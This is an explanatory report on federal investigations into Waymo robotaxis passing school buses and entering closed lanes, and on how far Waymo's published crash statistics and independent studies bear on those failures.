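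In the query, NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the incidents that came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or broader recall. Opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and as of early December, NHTSA has not announced a result.

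St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that the query covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's own vehicles. That number is equal to 65% of the 4,488 cars in the November 2026 recalls. It is also 172 fewer than in the original recall, perhaps because some of those cars have since left the fleet.

NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, but its summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, far fewer than the district's own count. NHTSA may have listed only citations from after the remedy date. Austin's records imply between five and eight of those by mid-January, depending on when the last three violations in the November letter happened.

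Waymo said in response that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no school-bus citations since March.

A separate federal investigation concerns a Waymo car that hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume*, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is also investigating. The collision did not involve a school bus, so it is not evidence about the recall, but it raises the related question of how cautiously a robotaxi should drive where children are likely to appear.

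### Did the fix fail?

The meaning of NHTSA's "majority" depends on when the agency stopped counting incidents, a date it has not made public. About 13 weeks of school passed between the start of the 2025 school year and the end of the installation. If NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, about 35 weeks of school followed, and most incidents would have come after the fix even if the weekly number had fallen by 60%. If the count stopped in mid-January, only about six weeks followed, and a majority would mean that the weekly number had more than doubled.

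In Austin's records, unlike NHTSA's, most violations came before the installation was complete (at least 16 of the 24 known by mid-January). NHTSA must therefore have counted other incidents, from later months, other cities, or Waymo's own monitoring. Waymo's monitoring could have found many more, because a car can pass a bus without a camera or police officer recording it.

That could also reconcile NHTSA's statement with Waymo's. The later incidents may have happened mostly in the winter, before further updates improved the cars, or Waymo may still be finding incidents that drew no citation. Even so, if Waymo's statement is complete, the lack of citations since March is very unlikely to be luck. Austin was recording about one violation a week in the winter, and there have been roughly 20 weeks of school since March. Better software or routes that avoid school buses could explain the drop.

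There is good evidence that some violations had causes other than the recalled fault. Austin's count began in the first week of classes in August, before the new release was widespread. Education Week reported that Atlanta had nine violations dating back to May. Waymo connected only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes cars that did not stop at all, whereas the recall concerned cars that had stopped or were stopping.

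The clearest example of another cause occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

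In that account, the software could not determine whether the signals were active, the employee gave the wrong answer, and the system let that answer release the car. Nothing in the account suggests that the car moved because it seemed to be blocking the bus. Waymo had been collecting data with the district on the light patterns of the district's buses, so it may already have suspected a problem with recognising them. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

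The hotfix may therefore have worked as designed, while cars continued to pass buses for other reasons. Waymo could fairly say that it had repaired the defect it reported. But passing a bus is just as dangerous to a child crossing the road whatever the cause, so NHTSA has good reason to seek a broader remedy if the recall covers only one of several causes.

### Counting encounters

Growth could also have increased the number of violations without making the cars worse. The expected number of violations is the number of stopped school buses the cars meet times the chance of illegally passing each one. Suppose the cars met 2,000 stopped buses a week before the fix and illegally passed one in 500, or four a week. If they later met 3,000 a week and illegally passed one in 1,000, there would be three violations a week. The fix would have halved the risk per encounter, but the weekly count would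 have fallen by only a quarter.

This explanation probably matters less for NHTSA's query than for the whole fleet, because the query covers a fixed group of 2,895 cars. Those cars could still meet more buses if they drive more during school hours.

Waymo has said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to Education Week. If the number were 3,000 a week, the 12 citations linked to the recalled fault, which span seven weeks, would come to about one for every 1,750 encounters. The true rate of violations would be higher, since the first known case drew no citation.

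In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent the day after Waymo's recall decision, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it also requested the software version, video, details of any involvement by remote staff, and an explanation of the car's decision.

Those answers would do much to distinguish the possible explanations. If updated cars still moved because they seemed to be blocking another vehicle, the fix failed. If the logs instead show missed signals or wrong answers from remote staff, the violations had other causes. If the violation rate per encounter fell while encounters rose, the cars improved despite the larger number of violations. The comparison would need to separate buses ahead, oncoming buses and buses approached from a side street, because a change in the mix could alter the average rate.

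The public may never see these figures. Waymo's answers about the Santa Monica collision, as published by NHTSA, did not include the response to a similar question about how many times each car had driven through a school zone.

### Comparison with human drivers

Human drivers in the United States pass stopped school buses 39.3 million times a year, according to a 2025 survey cited by the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. In Austin, Waymo vehicles accounted for 24 of the more than 7,000 violations by all vehicles, or about 0.3%.

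Waymo's share of the area's vehicles was also tiny, at roughly 100 cars in Austin out of about two million in the metropolitan area. Its cars therefore accounted for around 70 times as many violations as their share of vehicles would predict. But a robotaxi drives for much of the day and meets far more buses than a private car does, and many vehicles in the area seldom enter the school district. If only a quarter of them drive there regularly, the factor falls to about 17. These adjustments might explain the whole difference, but the figures don't support the idea that Waymo's cars were better than human drivers at this task.

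Human drivers can set a poor standard. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

Austin's bus cameras could provide a fairer comparison. The published totals include only vehicles that passed illegally, but the district could also count the vehicles that waited at a sample of stops. That would give the rate of illegal passes per encounter for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same streets at the same times of day.

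## Waymo's safety record and what it can show about these failures

Waymo often answers criticism of its cars by citing their crash record, as it did when parents and officials in Austin complained about how the cars behaved around school buses. In November 2026, alongside the news of California's freeway restriction, Potter cited the company's latest figures, which show 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone. The evidence for these figures is good on city streets, but they exclude freeways. Most of the failures behind the recalls also injured nobody, so they could not have changed the figures.

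### The latest figures

Waymo publishes its safety figures on its Safety Impact website. The latest update covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of those miles, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. The total covers only these five areas and leaves out newer markets such as Miami.

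Waymo compares its number of crashes with a human benchmark, the number average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
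| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |

The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. If the true average were six, or only one, there could easily be three by chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for three events puts the reduction between 85% and 99%.

Waymo's earlier figures were 92% in March 2026, according to Waymo, and 94% over 220 million miles, according to Quartz (2026). The number of serious crashes apparently stayed at about three as the miles grew. One more would lower the latest figure to 93%.

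Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to police. They do not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in those two comparisons.

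### The 2025 study

The method comes mainly from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study led by Waymo researchers. They used the reports that NHTSA requires to identify Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, sorted them into eleven types, and compared each type with human crashes on similar roads.

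The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with injuries than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). Waymo also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no crash type was significantly more common than in the benchmark.

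None of the eleven crash types is specific to work zones or emergency scenes. If a robotaxi drove through cones and hit a road worker, the researchers would count it as a pedestrian crash, along with collisions at crosswalks. A large drop in crosswalk collisions could therefore hide a new danger to road workers.

In the latest data, Waymo's advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 for the benchmark. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 for the benchmark. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

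The benchmark's mileage data are yearly averages, so it doesn't account for higher crash rates late at night. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes a newer peer-reviewed Waymo study that matched human driving by hour and day of the week as well as place. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than the matched human benchmark, with 189 of that difference occurring between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The share of driving done overnight is about four times as high for Waymo's fleet as for human drivers, so a benchmark that ignores the hour probably understates Waymo's advantage.

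### Independent checks

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared robotaxis with human drivers and tried to correct for a basic difference in reporting. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing.

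The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which made the robotaxis' record look worse.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

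Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but errors of judgement are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which would mean the researchers wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged too minor to report.

The study is not fully independent of Waymo, since the company supplied the mileage. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with several Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such studies. But they chose a different method from Waymo's and reached a similar conclusion.

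*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving recent car models, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

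*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes automated cars and human drivers have, so it does not need mileage data. Its results match Waymo's studies on which types have become less common, but this method cannot show how often the cars crash.

### Criticism of the benchmark

Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, called human drivers a "way too low" bar. Teoh and colleagues make the related point that a robotaxi is not "safe" just because it beats average human crash rates, which include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

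The objection is fair, but a stricter standard would probably not reverse the result. Suppose such drivers caused half of the 58 serious crashes in Waymo's benchmark while driving almost none of the miles. The remaining drivers would have had 29, and Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer. A careful, sober driver is still a better model for how a robotaxi should respond to a line of cones, which most people don't drive through.

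The choice of benchmark matters more in individual cities, as the differences from human drivers show:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes | Teoh and colleagues: all reportable crashes | Teoh and colleagues: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | −84% | +3% | No Waymo injury crashes |

The Austin result from Teoh and colleagues means little, because Waymo had only two reportable crashes there in about half a million miles. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Their benchmark covered Oakland and other surrounding places and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo's adds those crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most.

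Even on a harsh test, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 64% lower than the benchmark. The test compares Waymo's rate of 0.67 with the lower benchmark, which is 1.87 after the same correction for unreported crashes (1.27 ÷ 0.68). Waymo therefore clearly has an advantage in San Francisco, though its size is quite uncertain.

Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes, 31 of which involved an empty Waymo car, and those 31 were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries. That is a good answer, but the absence of a driver still accounts for some of the reduction in injuries.

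### Failures that the crash record misses

Freeways are the largest omission. Waymo excludes them from its comparison because its cars have driven too few miles there, and Teoh and colleagues' data end before the public freeway service began. Neither analysis therefore provides direct evidence about the roads where California barred the cars.

Good results on city streets do not easily carry over to freeways, because human drivers are safer on freeways than on city streets. Awan reports that in the 50 largest US urban areas, the rate of fatal crashes on surface streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways. If human drivers had a hypothetical 0.1 serious crashes per million freeway miles, Waymo would need to drive about 30 million freeway miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

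Waymo's crash data also omit mistakes that don't end in contact. When a car drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, or passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing, those miles count as safe if they are counted at all. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, noted in March that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

A robotaxi stopped at floodwater can block a street and delay an ambulance, but Waymo's comparison does not count this harm because it includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo vehicle. It also leaves out a crash in which another driver swerves around the robotaxi and hits a third car. Requiring contact is reasonable because police data do not list untouched vehicles either, but it leaves this kind of harm out of both sides of the comparison.

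The averages also combine many software releases, so a problem in one release may barely change them. Suppose a faulty update doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks while the fleet drove 4 million miles a week. It would cause about five extra injury crashes. Adding them to Waymo's total of roughly 183 would reduce its advantage over human drivers from 82.1% to 81.6%, both of which round to 82%. This limitation applies to the school-bus recall, because Waymo traced the defect to a single release.

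Waymo also does not yet compare fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles to show a difference in such rare events. It groups them with serious injuries, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of how many deaths its cars prevent.

### What 24 incursions without a collision can show

The closed-lane incidents themselves are more direct evidence. Rivers reports that none of the eleven in the autumn involved a collision. Let *p* be the chance that an incursion ends in one. If the incursions were independent, the chance of eleven in a row without a collision would be (1 − *p*)<sup>11</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

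*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/11</sup> ≈ 24%

A quarter is the upper bound on the risk that an incursion ends in a crash. The risk itself may be far below 1%, but eleven incidents without a collision are too few to rule out a risk of, say, one in five. Adding the 13 spring incursions, which also caused no collisions, lowers the bound to 1 − 0.05<sup>1/24</sup>, or about 12%.

The 12% upper bound is too low because the incursions came in clusters, and a second car entering the same closure adds little information about the risk at another. All 13 spring incursions happened on three days. In the autumn, three cars entered the Burlingame closure and three more entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. If each of the three spring days and each of these two autumn groups counts as one test, and the five other autumn incidents count separately, there were ten tests and the upper bound rises to 26%. The cars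 in a group did not meet exactly the same conditions, so the right upper bound is probably between 12% and 26%.

An incursion into a closed lane with no crew or machinery in it also shows little about whether a robotaxi would hit a worker. Waymo has not said how many of the 24 incursions brought a car near people on foot.

Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 independent incursions without a collision, and Waymo should not seek these out. The company could learn more by replaying its existing recordings in simulation, with a worker or truck moved into the car's path, and checking whether the car would have stopped.

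### Average safety and shared faults

Waymo's safety case rests on the crashes its cars prevent. In March it estimated that its fleet was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or roughly 45 a year. The autumn incursions into closed lanes came at a rate of about 100 a year. Even if 26% of those ended in a collision, and every collision seriously hurt someone, the fleet would still prevent more serious crashes than it caused in closed lanes. A city that banned robotaxis because of these failures would probably have more injuries.

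*New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* gives the view of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety offices. Its head, Jonathan Adkins, objects that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Human drivers also enter work zones and kill road workers. Waymo can install a good fix on every car within days, which nobody can do with human drivers.

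The opposing argument is that robotaxis endanger people who did not choose the risk, and that the risk can grow quickly. Unlike a passenger, a road worker does not choose to have a robotaxi drive through the cones, and fewer crashes at city intersections do not protect that worker. A shared fault can also repeat across the fleet before the company understands it, as it did when seven cars entered a Bay Area work zone on one day. For human drivers, last year's crash rate is a fairly good guide to next year's because millions of people are unlikely to start making the same new mistake at once, but a robotaxi fleet can do so after one update.

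The measured benefit comes from city streets and the closed-lane danger comes from freeways, so Waymo can keep its cars off freeways and still keep most of its estimated reduction in crashes. The crash record is therefore a strong argument against banning the service but a weak one against the freeway restriction. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a similar caution from the institute's president, David Harkey, who said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

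Waymo's cars could still turn out to be safer overall than human drivers on freeways, even for road workers. To show that, Waymo would need to publish its freeway crashes and miles, the number of closures its cars passed, and how many they entered. Researchers would also need the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes. If robotaxis did so less often per closure, the restriction could put workers at greater risk.
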